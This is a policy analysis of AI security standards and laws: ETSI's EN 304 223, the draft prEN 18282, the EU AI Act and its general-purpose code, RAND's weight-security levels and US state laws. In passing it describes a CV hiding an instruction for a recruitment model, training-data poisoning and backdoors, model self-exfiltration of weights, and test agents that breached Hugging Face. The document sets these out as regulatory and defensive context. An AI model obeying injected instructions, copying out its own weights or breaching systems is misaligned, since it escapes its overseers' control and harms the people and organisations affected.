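The delay need not prevent all checking. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* explains that a first, second or third party can carry out an assessment. In this case:

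- The AI developer can check itself and declare that it conforms (first party).
- A customer can check the developer, for example before signing a contract (second party).
- An independent organisation can do it (third party).

But without a common method, two assessors could reach different conclusions about the same company. A bank's own assessor might insist on seeing the results of an attack on the model, while a certifier might accept a document describing the company's testing procedure.

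### Checking one provision

The requirement to publish hashes for shared model components is one of the easier ones to check. Suppose the fraud-detection company has sent banks 12 monthly releases, each with three files: the weights, the settings and the code that prepares the payment data. An assessor could reasonably ask for:

1. the inventory, to establish which of the company's files other organisations have received
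2. the published hash of each of the 36 files, with the date and place of publication
3. access to the files by the same route the banks use, so that the assessor can calculate the hashes independently
4. the release procedure, to see who calculates each hash and at what point
5. the release notes or instructions that tell the banks where to find the hashes.

This list is illustrative and is not ETSI's method. The third item matters most because it doesn't rely on the company's own account. An assessor who only read the release procedure could pass a company with a good procedure that its engineers no longer follow.

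The assessor should also check all 36 files, which a short program can do in minutes. If one file has no hash, a random sample of six has only a one-in-six chance of including it. Sampling makes more sense for slower checks, such as whether each employee's security training suits their job.

Even this simple provision requires some judgement. ETSI does not define "model components", so it is unclear whether the developer must publish a hash for a system prompt supplied with a model. A company that offers its model only through an API may have given no files to anyone. The right result is then "not applicable", and a certificate that simply reported a pass would mislead customers.

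If the company passes, the banks know that it published correct hashes for the files the assessor checked. They still don't know whether:

- someone poisoned the training data or altered the weights before the company calculated the hashes
- their own staff compare the hashes before installing a new version
- the company will publish a correct hash with next month's release.

The banks are responsible for the second point, so an assessment of the developer would not cover it. The third is a general weakness of one-off audits, because a developer may retrain its model many times before the next visit. To address this problem, ETSI (2026) published TS 104 008 on 27 January, a specification for automated, continuing assessment of AI systems that change through updates and retraining. Hashes would suit this approach well, since software could compare the published hash with the file after every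 release.

Other provisions, such as those on "proportionate" protection for weights and on withstanding attacks, are much harder to automate, or even to assess once. An assessor can confirm that a company encrypted the weights and ran 300 attack prompts, but needs an agreed threshold to decide whether that was enough. The provisions are trackable, as ETSI says, in the sense that a company can record its progress on all 72. TS 104 216 will be most useful if it sets thresholds for the vague provisions, because competent assessors could probably agree on most of the hash check without it.

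### Certificates and adopters

Uptake of EN 304 223 is difficult to measure because the standard does not create a certification scheme or a public register of companies that follow it, and ETSI's January 2026 announcement named no adopters. Estonia and Slovenia "adopted" the standard in the sense that their standards bodies published it, which does not show that any company there uses it.

A supplier can still claim to conform, and an independent firm could offer to check the claim. A buyer should then ask who did the assessment, which provisions they treated as not applicable, which version of the model they examined, and whether they tested the system or only read documents. A buyer can't get these answers from certificates for other standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001.

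More rigorous product testing may come later. Common Criteria is an international system under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smart cards. ISO has registered a project, ISO/IEC 26160, to explain how evaluators should apply Common Criteria to AI. The project is at an early stage, so it offers little help to a company choosing an AI supplier now.

### Is it a harmonised standard under the AI Act?

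EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but the evidence indicates that ETSI did not write it as a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Following it therefore does not give a company a presumption of compliance with the Act.

EN 304 223 does not appear to have been written to support an EU law. The clearest sign is that it lacks both the reference to a European Commission request and the annex matching clauses to legal requirements that such standards normally include. It cites the AI Act only as an informative reference and to compare roles, and its Estonian catalogue entry lists "None" under directives or regulations. Its cover says only "European Standard", whereas ETSI put "Harmonised European Standard" on the cover of *Cybersecurity requirements for routers, modems intended for the connection to the internet* (2026), a draft intended to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

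The names and some of ETSI's publicity make this easy to get wrong. ETSI announced TS 104 008 as "aligned with the EU AI Act", but that description has no legal effect by itself. A technical report, TR 104 065 (ETSI, 2025), compares the Act with ETSI's work programme to find gaps. A company can use a comparison like this for planning, but can't rely on it for the presumption of conformity.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the Act. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, produced the draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). The project started on 2 October 2024, according to the German standards institute's entry for the draft (DIN, 2026). Hallensleben (2025) reports that the working group responsible for the draft collaborates with ETSI and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and that the committee has about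 200 experts from some 25 countries as direct members. The UK's standards body belongs to CEN and CENELEC, so British experts could comment on this draft too.

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | UK AI code | European Commission request |
| Status | Adopted December 2025 | Draft issued for comment in May 2026 |
| Systems covered | AI systems intended for deployment | Mainly those the AI Act classes as high-risk |
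| Type of security | Ordinary and AI-specific | AI-specific only |
| Arrangement | By phase of the system's life | By vulnerability, threat and countermeasure |
| Annex matching it to the AI Act | No | Yes |
| Length | 16 pages | At least 55 pages |

The CEN-CENELEC committee's draft supports Article 15(5) of the Act, on the cybersecurity of high-risk systems. It covers data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model fail, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. For each, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve an attack, and to control its consequences. A separate clause covers threats to generative AI.

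The CEN-CENELEC draft is also more specific about testing than ETSI's standard. ETSI did not restore the red-teaming recommendation that DSIT had dropped, whereas the draft has clauses on red-team testing, resistance to poisoning, and how much testers should assume an attacker knows. It also has a clause on acceptance criteria, which an assessor needs to decide whether a test result is good enough.

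Some of this may be hard to test, since a model with a well-hidden backdoor could still pass a test for poisoning. The draft allows for immature techniques by letting a provider replace a measure that is not "reasonably attainable" with another, as long as the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation. This is sensible given the state of the research, but assessors will again have to judge explanations as well as results.

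A company that sells a high-risk system can't rely on prEN 18282 for all its security, because the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. The company could reasonably use EN 304 223 for the baseline and prEN 18282 for the AI-specific measures and tests. The two overlap on poisoning and documentation, so it could use some of the same records for both.

Preparing this way carries some risk because prEN 18282 is still a draft. The German enquiry on DIN's edition of *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) ran until 15 July 2026, and the committee can change the text in response to comments. The final version will not count as a harmonised standard until the Commission cites it, and even then it will support compliance only with the legal requirements it covers.

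## What do binding laws require?

The UK AI code and EN 304 223 are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. It sets separate security duties for high-risk AI systems (Article 15) and for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55). Some US states have also passed laws, though California's mainly requires large developers to publish their security practices and follow them.

### High-risk systems

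An AI system is high-risk under the Act if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its use is on a list that includes recruitment, credit scoring, education and policing. A chatbot that screens job applications is on the list. The fraud-detection company's model is not, because the entry on credit scoring has an exception for detecting financial fraud. The eight-person firm's contract model is probably not on the list either, since the list covers AI that assists judges but not AI for private law firms.

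Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Under Article 15(5), high-risk systems must be "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". For the recruitment chatbot, these could be:

- **Outputs:** an applicant hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to rank it first.
- **Performance:** somebody plants bad examples in the training data, and the model starts rejecting good engineers.
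- **Use:** an intruder turns the chatbot into a tool for reading other people's applications.

The binding text of Article 15 requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, although the plain-language summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions only prevention. The binding text lists the same threats as the CEN-CENELEC draft, including data poisoning and attacks on confidentiality. A provider that filtered its training data but could not detect a poisoned model would therefore struggle to show that it complied.

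The wording leaves some doubt about whether insiders are covered. An engineer who deliberately mislabels training data is not obviously a "third party", and may be authorised to edit the data. But the sentence on data poisoning does not depend on who the attacker is, so a careful provider would assume that it covers employees. Theft is also not clearly covered, because someone who copies a model alters nothing. The duty to prevent it rests on the words "confidentiality attacks".

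For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, Article 15 also requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The rule is about bias, but the same controls could make it harder for users to corrupt a system on purpose, as they did with Microsoft's Tay chatbot.

The Act requires security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", but sets no measurable threshold for them. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance, but the paragraph on benchmarks does not mention cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, and notes that researchers had paid little attention to them. Until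 harmonised standards are ready, each provider has to decide what resilience means for its own product and be prepared to defend the decision.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on sale by the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design.

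For most of the listed uses, the provider will check its own system and declare that it complies. National authorities can then investigate and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a recruitment start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined no more than €60,000.

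### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common rule of thumb for language models is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest model in the poisoning study by Souly and colleagues had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. Training it therefore took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/500 of the threshold. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model does not normally become its provider, because the Commission's guidelines require the changes to use more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original.

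Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate", but an explanatory recital mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft and attempts to get around safety measures.

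These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the postponement of the high-risk rules did not change that date. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), or EU general-purpose AI code, describes them in detail. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a provider complies with the Act. The chapter is relevant only to a limited number of providers of the most advanced models, according to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency.

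### The attackers in the EU code

Each signatory must define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers that its security measures are meant to stop. The goal has to take account of what the company's models can do now and what it expects them to do later. It must include at least:

- **Non-state outsiders.** The code describes an operation by roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.
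- **Insiders.** These include senior managers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have taken a job at the company. The definition also covers AI models with access to sensitive resources, and accidental leaks.
- **Any other attackers the company expects.**

The code does not name foreign intelligence agencies. A company whose model would interest them could hardly leave them out of the third category in good faith, but the code sets no threshold above which a company must include them. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore set different goals.

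Including AI models among the insiders is unusual for a security document. The concern was self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. Signatories must reduce this risk by running models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model's code can reach.

### Protecting unreleased weights

Weights count as unreleased until the public can download them, so a company can sell a model through an API for years and still have to protect them. The code lists measures for each way the weights might get out:

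| Risk | Measure |
|---|---|
| A forgotten copy | A secure register of every device and location that stores the weights |
| Copying to an unapproved device | Access controls, with an alert if somebody tries it |
| Theft from storage or in transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a dedicated security chip |
| Theft while the model is running | Decryption only into temporary memory and, as appropriate, hardware that protects data during use |
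| Physical intrusion | Restricted entry to data centres and regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices |
| Misuse of approved access | Reviews of who and what has access at least every six months, and limits on how fast data can leave |

The last measure works because the weights of a large model take up so much space. In a hypothetical case, the weights fill two terabytes and an intruder controls a program that can read them. If the program can send out 100 megabytes a second, copying all the weights takes about five and a half hours. If the company limits it to one megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. But the limit has to be high enough for the model to do its normal work.

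A signatory can replace any of the listed measures with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. It can also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable.

None of the security commitment applies to a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download a better model for free, but it makes less sense for sabotage, because an attacker who plants a backdoor in a weaker model can still harm its users.

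### Insiders and sabotage in the EU code

Unlike the UK AI code, the EU code has rules specifically for insiders. It requires background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. Signatories must also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, limit how many people can access the weights without a protected interface, and periodically test the integrity of their personnel.

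Sabotage gets much less attention. Apart from the sandboxes, the main measure is checking training data for tampering. The code does not require a second person to approve changes to the data. Under the code, an engineer who adds 250 doctored examples to a fine-tuning set would probably have passed a background check, and the examples might well pass an automated scan.

The imbalance comes from the commitment itself, which covers risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" and is mainly about keeping weights secret. Article 15 deals more directly with poisoning, but it covers only high-risk systems and does not apply yet. Under it, a company that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model may be responsible for guarding against poisoning in a model it did not train and cannot fully inspect.

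### Outside review and incident reports

Signatories must get regular security reviews from an independent outside party if their own expertise is inadequate, which they judge for themselves. Regardless of a signatory's expertise, the code also calls for software that detects suspicious activity, a security team to respond to it, and, "as appropriate" to the systemic risk, frequent red-teaming and rewards for people who find weaknesses in public-facing systems.

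By the time a model goes on the market, the signatory must normally send the AI Office a Model Report that describes the Security Goal, the measures in place and how they meet the goal. The report must include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. For its most capable models, the signatory must update the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed. The public gets at most a summary, with sensitive details removed.

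The code also sets deadlines for the reports that the Act requires "without undue delay". If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of its weights, the provider must send an initial report within five days of learning about that involvement. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

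If a provider discovers on 1 October that an intruder has copied its weights, it must report the incident by 6 October and, if the incident is still unresolved, send an update by 3 November. If it resolves the incident on 20 November, the final report is due by 19 January. The first report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm and the chain of events, so the provider can file it before finding the root cause.

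The rule covers attacks by a model as well as theft of one. Agents from an OpenAI test breached Hugging Face, which fits the rule's description of a serious breach that a model's involvement led to.

### RAND's five security levels

Much of the thinking behind these rules comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation's study of how to stop attackers from stealing model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and national security officials. It identified 38 ways to steal the weights, from using stolen passwords to armed break-ins, and asked the experts how feasible each would be for five groups of attackers. It then worked out what a company would need to stop each group.

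| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, a second proof of identity at login, basic training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Individual professionals, and skilled groups making a limited effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws |
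| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
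| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A handful of operations that such a state puts first | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Multiple layers matter because any security measure can fail. If each layer had a 10% chance of failing (an illustrative figure, not a RAND estimate) and the failures were unrelated, an attacker would get through two layers 1% of the time and four layers 0.01% of the time. But if one administrator's password opens all four layers, an attacker who steals it can get through all of them.

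RAND warned that SL2 does not protect against insiders, although they are among the biggest risks for a company at that level. It also concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A later project has begun to write requirements for SL5. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, now in its first revision, aims for data-centre rules that developers can update and that interfere as little as possible with their work.

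The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about whether limiting the output rate works and how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most. RAND presented its lists as a starting point for security teams, not as a compliance regime.

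The levels also cover only part of AI security. RAND left out data poisoning and other attacks on integrity, so a company could reach SL3 and still train on tampered data. The original levels didn't cover a company's research ideas either, which an employee can memorize and take with them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to these ideas, listing 44 ways to obtain them and defining a separate set of five levels.

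### Did the EU adopt the RAND levels?

The third draft of the EU code set RAND's SL3 goal or an equivalent as the minimum. The final version does not mention any level and cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that companies can compare their measures with in the Model Report.

The change was smaller than it looks, because every Security Goal must include the same two attackers as SL3: well-equipped criminals and insiders. The measures differ more, since the final code does not include two independent layers of security or approval by several people for access to the weights, both of which RAND puts at SL3. But it does include staff integrity testing and hardware that protects weights during use, which RAND puts at SL4. A company could therefore comply with the code without meeting all of the SL3 benchmark.

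There was a reasonable case for dropping the number, because RAND did not write its benchmarks as legal requirements and particular measures may become outdated as technology changes. But "SL3" would have given customers and regulators a quick way to compare companies. They now have to read each company's Security Goal, which may not be public in full.

### The UK's "proportionate protections"

The EU code is clearer than the UK AI code about what protection should be proportionate to. A signatory has to consider how capable its model is and whether its measures would stop ten professionals with €1 million. An assessor could design a test around that attacker, whereas the UK provision on weights does not identify one.

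Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025), a law firm's summary of the UK AI code, lists this provision as a duty of Developers only. A bank that hosts a supplier's confidential model therefore has no specific duty to protect the weights, although it must protect sensitive data generally as a System Operator. The EU code partly avoids this problem by requiring the provider to account for every stored copy, wherever it is.

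The UK's flexibility is easier to defend for small developers. The firm with the contract model could not afford defences against a €1 million operation, and few criminals would spend that much to steal its clients' contracts. The UK government could keep the flexibility and still require each developer to write down which attackers it is protecting against. A small firm might need only one paragraph, which would be much more informative to customers than the word "proportionate".

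### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules' first year was a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet them. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

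An investigation of a company's security could go through several stages:

1. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue with the provider.
2. The Commission can request documents and information, such as records of who has access to the weights. It must explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline.
3. If the information is insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model.
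4. It can ask the provider to fix the problem, restrict sales of the model, or withdraw or recall it.
5. It can impose a fine, after giving the provider a chance to respond to its preliminary findings.

A recall can stop a company from selling a model, but it can't retrieve stolen weights. The power to ask questions before a breach is therefore more useful for security than the power to act afterwards.

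The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for inadequate security, and also for refusing a request or giving incomplete or misleading answers.

A provider that signs the code has already described its security in its Model Report, and the European Commission must take its commitments into account when setting a fine. The Commission reports that signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. A provider that does not sign has to "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It will probably have to answer more basic questions, because the AI Office will not have the same reports to start from.

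### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It does not single out AI, but it would normally cover an AI app that customers install. It generally does not cover a model that customers reach only through a website or API, unless the model is a necessary part of a covered product.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, or that a severe incident has affected its security. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027, including designing products securely and providing free security updates throughout a support period that is usually at least five years. The update requirement is stricter than the UK AI code, which asks for security updates only "where possible".

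A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer must show in its declaration that the system reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, so it still has to deal with threats such as data poisoning. The maximum fine for breaking the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

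### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main security duty applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The compute threshold is ten times the EU's.

These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. Among other things, they must describe the cybersecurity practices they use to protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This short phrase covers tampering as well as theft, and insiders as well as outsiders. The EU code covers these subjects over several pages, some better than others.

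California's law does not set a minimum level of protection. A developer has to describe its approach, follow it and avoid misleading statements about it. If its published framework promises only modest security, it can comply by providing only that. A developer may also remove details from the published version to protect trade secrets or its cybersecurity, so outsiders may not learn enough to judge how strong its protections are. The law relies on developers not wanting to publish a weak plan, and on the state's ability to penalise them for breaking their promises.

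The incident rules also count unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer then has 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This part of the definition would not cover a theft by a criminal group that had not yet used the weights. Under the EU code, the developer would have to report the same theft within five days, when there might still be time to limit the harm.

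California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with up to 3% under the AI Act.

**New York.** Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

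**Illinois.** SB 315 adds audits, starting in 2028. Audits could address the main weakness of California's approach, which is that the public can't check whether a developer protects its weights the way it claims to. An auditor with enough access could compare the published framework with the login records and test whether copying a large file triggers an alert. The results will depend on how much access auditors get and whether they have clear criteria. Assessors face the same problem with the European standard.

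The table compares the laws whose security duties and penalties are described above. The attackers listed for Article 55 come from the EU code, which is voluntary.

| Law | Who is covered | What is protected | Against whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The system's use, outputs and performance | Unauthorised third parties | Usually the provider first, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) |
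| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model and its physical infrastructure | Criminal groups, insiders and other expected attackers | The Commission, through the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| Cyber Resilience Act (mostly from December 2027) | Makers of connected hardware and software | The product and its data | Attackers in general | The maker or an outside body, then national authorities | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover, whichever is higher |
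| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Unreleased model weights | Internal or external parties | The attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Unreleased model weights | Internal or external parties | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

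## Should the requirements stay voluntary?

The UK AI code is voluntary, though data protection law still covers any personal data a developer trains on. In its call for views, DSIT said it would work with interested groups to "determine if regulatory action is needed", and it planned to base that decision partly on its monitoring of the code.

### The case for a voluntary code

DSIT's main arguments for a voluntary code were flexibility and timing. A code based on principles can change as the technology does, and gives companies some choice in how they meet it. That flexibility matters for problems such as prompt injection, which has no reliable remedy yet, because a law requiring today's best defence might soon be out of date. A voluntary text can also progress quickly, as the UK AI code did at ETSI.

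DSIT also wanted international agreement before it considered regulation. In its consultation response, techUK pointed out that many AI developers work in several countries, and said it was "critical that the UK does not take a siloed route". A company that already has to keep records for the EU's AI Act would gain little from keeping a slightly different set for the UK. This argument is weaker now that Europe has an agreed text, EN 304 223, that a UK law could refer to.

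Some respondents to the call for views agreed with DSIT that regulation would be a burden, particularly for smaller companies. In a DSIT survey published in July 2026, companies that sell AI security services estimated that 37% of their most popular services cost a customer £50,000 a year or more, while 35% cost nothing. DSIT concluded that cost was less likely to be a significant barrier for small developers. That is optimistic, because the estimates cover customers of all sizes and don't show whether the free services would be enough to meet the code. But the burden on small firms is a reason to exempt them or ask less of them, as California does with its revenue threshold. It has little bearing on whether large developers should face binding rules.

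A better reason for caution is that researchers have tested few of the recommended measures on live systems, so a law could force companies to pay for measures that don't work. Delaying a law helps only if someone finds out in the meantime which measures work.

### The case for compulsion

A minority of respondents wanted DSIT to make at least some of the requirements compulsory immediately, and a smaller group wanted this later. DSIT did not report either group's reasons. The usual economic argument for compulsory requirements is that a developer pays for security while other people bear much of the harm from a breach.

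Suppose following the code costs a developer £20,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a successful attack by ten percentage points. An attack would cost the developer £100,000 and its customers £400,000. Following the code would then prevent an average of £50,000 of losses a year, which is more than it costs. But only £10,000 of that saving would go to the developer, so the developer would save money by ignoring the code. These figures are invented, and contracts or lawsuits could shift more of the loss back to the developer.

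Customers could also correct the problem by paying more for secure products, but most businesses in DSIT's 2024 survey either expected no particular security features from AI companies or weren't sure if they expected any. In the UK government's *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy*, ministers presented the final code as a way to give businesses and public services the confidence to use AI. Customers have little reason for that confidence unless they know which suppliers follow the code.

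A voluntary code may also appeal most to the companies that need it least. Some of the security firms in the July 2026 survey said the code mainly confirmed what they already did. A company that dislikes a code can stay out, as Meta did with the EU general-purpose AI code.

Voluntary codes sometimes work. DSIT says all the major app store operators are implementing its voluntary code for app stores. There are only a few such operators, so officials can talk to each of them and the public can easily notice if one refuses. The same approach might work for the largest AI developers, but it is much less promising for the thousands of businesses that could become Developers under the UK AI code by adapting someone else's model.

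### What happened with connected devices

DSIT's own precedent is the 2018 code of 13 guidelines for connected devices, such as smart speakers and doorbells. The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act followed in 2022, and its security requirements took effect in April 2024. They made only three of the code's subjects compulsory: avoiding easily guessed default passwords, publishing a way to report security flaws, and stating how long a product will receive security updates.

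Outsiders can check the second of these by looking at a company's website. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) is the eighth in a series of such checks by the consultancy Copper Horse. The researchers identify the makers of best-selling devices at retailers around the world and check whether each has a vulnerability disclosure policy.

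| Year | Makers with a policy | Relevant event |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9.7% | UK publishes its voluntary code |
| 2019 | 13.3% | |
| 2020 | 18.9% | |
| 2021 | 21.6% | |
| 2022 | 27.1% | Parliament passes the Act |
| 2023 | 24.0% | Researchers greatly enlarge the sample |
| 2024 | 35.6% | UK requirements take effect |
| 2025 | 40.5% | |

Slow uptake of the UK's voluntary code for consumer IoT security helped make the case for a law. More than a year after the UK published the code, the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, reported that 86.7% of 330 makers had no way for people to report flaws (IoT Australia, *IoTSF makes a case for mandatory consumer IoT security*, 2020).

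The size of the law's effect is harder to determine. The share of makers with a policy grew by an average of 2.9 percentage points a year from 2018 to 2023, and by 8.3 points a year over the next two years. The 2023 figure was unusually low because the sample was bigger, which exaggerates the difference. Dividing the period at 2022 instead gives growth of 4.4 points a year before and 4.5 after. That comparison is also unfair, because makers new to the sample tend to do worse and pull down the later figures. Only 16 of the 68 makers added in 2025 had a policy.

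A stricter test, based on the UK Act, gives a clearer sign of the law's influence. To pass, a maker must have a policy and say how soon it expects to respond. The share that passed more than doubled between the 2023 and 2024 reports. It then rose from 21% (97 makers) to 28% (136 makers) in 2025, and some of the new policies mention the Act by name. The 28% is not a compliance rate, because the sample is global and includes makers that may not sell in the UK.

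Shops may give a better picture of what UK customers buy. Among the makers of popular devices at six UK retailers, the share with a policy rose from 73% in 2024 to 86% in 2025. At Currys, John Lewis and Argos it reached 100%. In a foreword to the report, the head of the IoT Security Foundation called the retailers' results proof that clear domestic regulation can work.

The results abroad make this less certain. At the US retailers the share rose from 45% to 78%, and at those in continental Europe from 61% to 77%, although neither place had an equivalent requirement in force. Makers often sell the same device in many countries, so the UK law may have improved products elsewhere. But the researchers also changed how they sampled shops. They counted 29 makers at Walmart in 2024 and only 15 in 2025, and a shorter list of best-sellers probably contains more well-known brands.

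A published policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the reports. Tefal's product manuals gave a web address for its policy, but by 2025 the link no longer worked. Peloton, which makes connected exercise equipment, responded to only 11% of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, the company that hosts its reporting system. Panesar and colleagues also found new policies hidden in the legal sections of websites, where a security researcher might not think to look.

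### How far does the comparison carry?

Judging by the device figures, few makers adopted a simple measure while it was voluntary, and the law probably persuaded some of the rest. AI differs from connected devices in some ways that strengthen the case for mandatory requirements and in others that weaken it.

Many AI developers sell to businesses, which may demand more than consumers do. Copper Horse also tracks 48 companies that make connected devices for businesses, and 44 of them (92%) had a disclosure policy, although the UK Act is aimed at consumer products. This is the best argument in the device data for leaving AI to the market. But the group is small and the researchers selected it themselves, and businesses that know what to ask of a device supplier may not know what to ask of an AI company.

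Enforcement would be harder for AI. Anyone can check online whether a company has published a reporting policy, but checking how it protects its model weights requires access to its systems. The device law also puts duties on importers and retailers, so a regulator can act against a UK shop if the maker is abroad. A foreign developer that sells access to a model through an API may have no UK importer or retailer.

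The device rules are also more precise than much of the UK AI code. A court would have much more trouble deciding whether a company's protection for its weights was "proportionate" than whether a doorbell had an easily guessed default password. The company would also have trouble knowing in advance whether its protection met the standard.

A law that followed the device precedent would therefore make a few of the 72 provisions mandatory and leave the rest voluntary. Good candidates are the duties to publish a reporting policy, release hashes for shared model components and record the sources of public training data, which even a small firm could meet cheaply. But such a law would cover what is easiest to check and leave out access to the weights, where a failure could do more harm. A rule on weights would have to define the attacker that developers must defend against, as the EU general-purpose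 AI code does, and would need inspectors or auditors with access to the company. It would therefore suit large developers better than small ones.

The precedent was also slow, with more than five years between the device code and the law. On the same schedule, the UK AI code would become law in about 2030.

### Who follows the UK AI code?

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament a few weeks after the code came out, the minister Vallance (2025) said DSIT would ask industry how to help businesses adopt the future ETSI standard. Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, announced in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the government had chosen a voluntary public pledge for the Cyber Governance Code. A similar pledge for AI developers would at least produce a list of those who had signed.

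The July 2026 survey gives an indirect indication of uptake. The research company Pye Tait contacted 127 companies that sell AI security services and got answers from 50 between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that:

- 92% had heard of the UK AI code, and 48% said they knew it in detail
- 50% referred to it when creating or selling their services, but only 16% when dealing with clients
- those who knew the code or the ETSI standard gave their expected influence on the company's work an average score of 6.1 out of 10.

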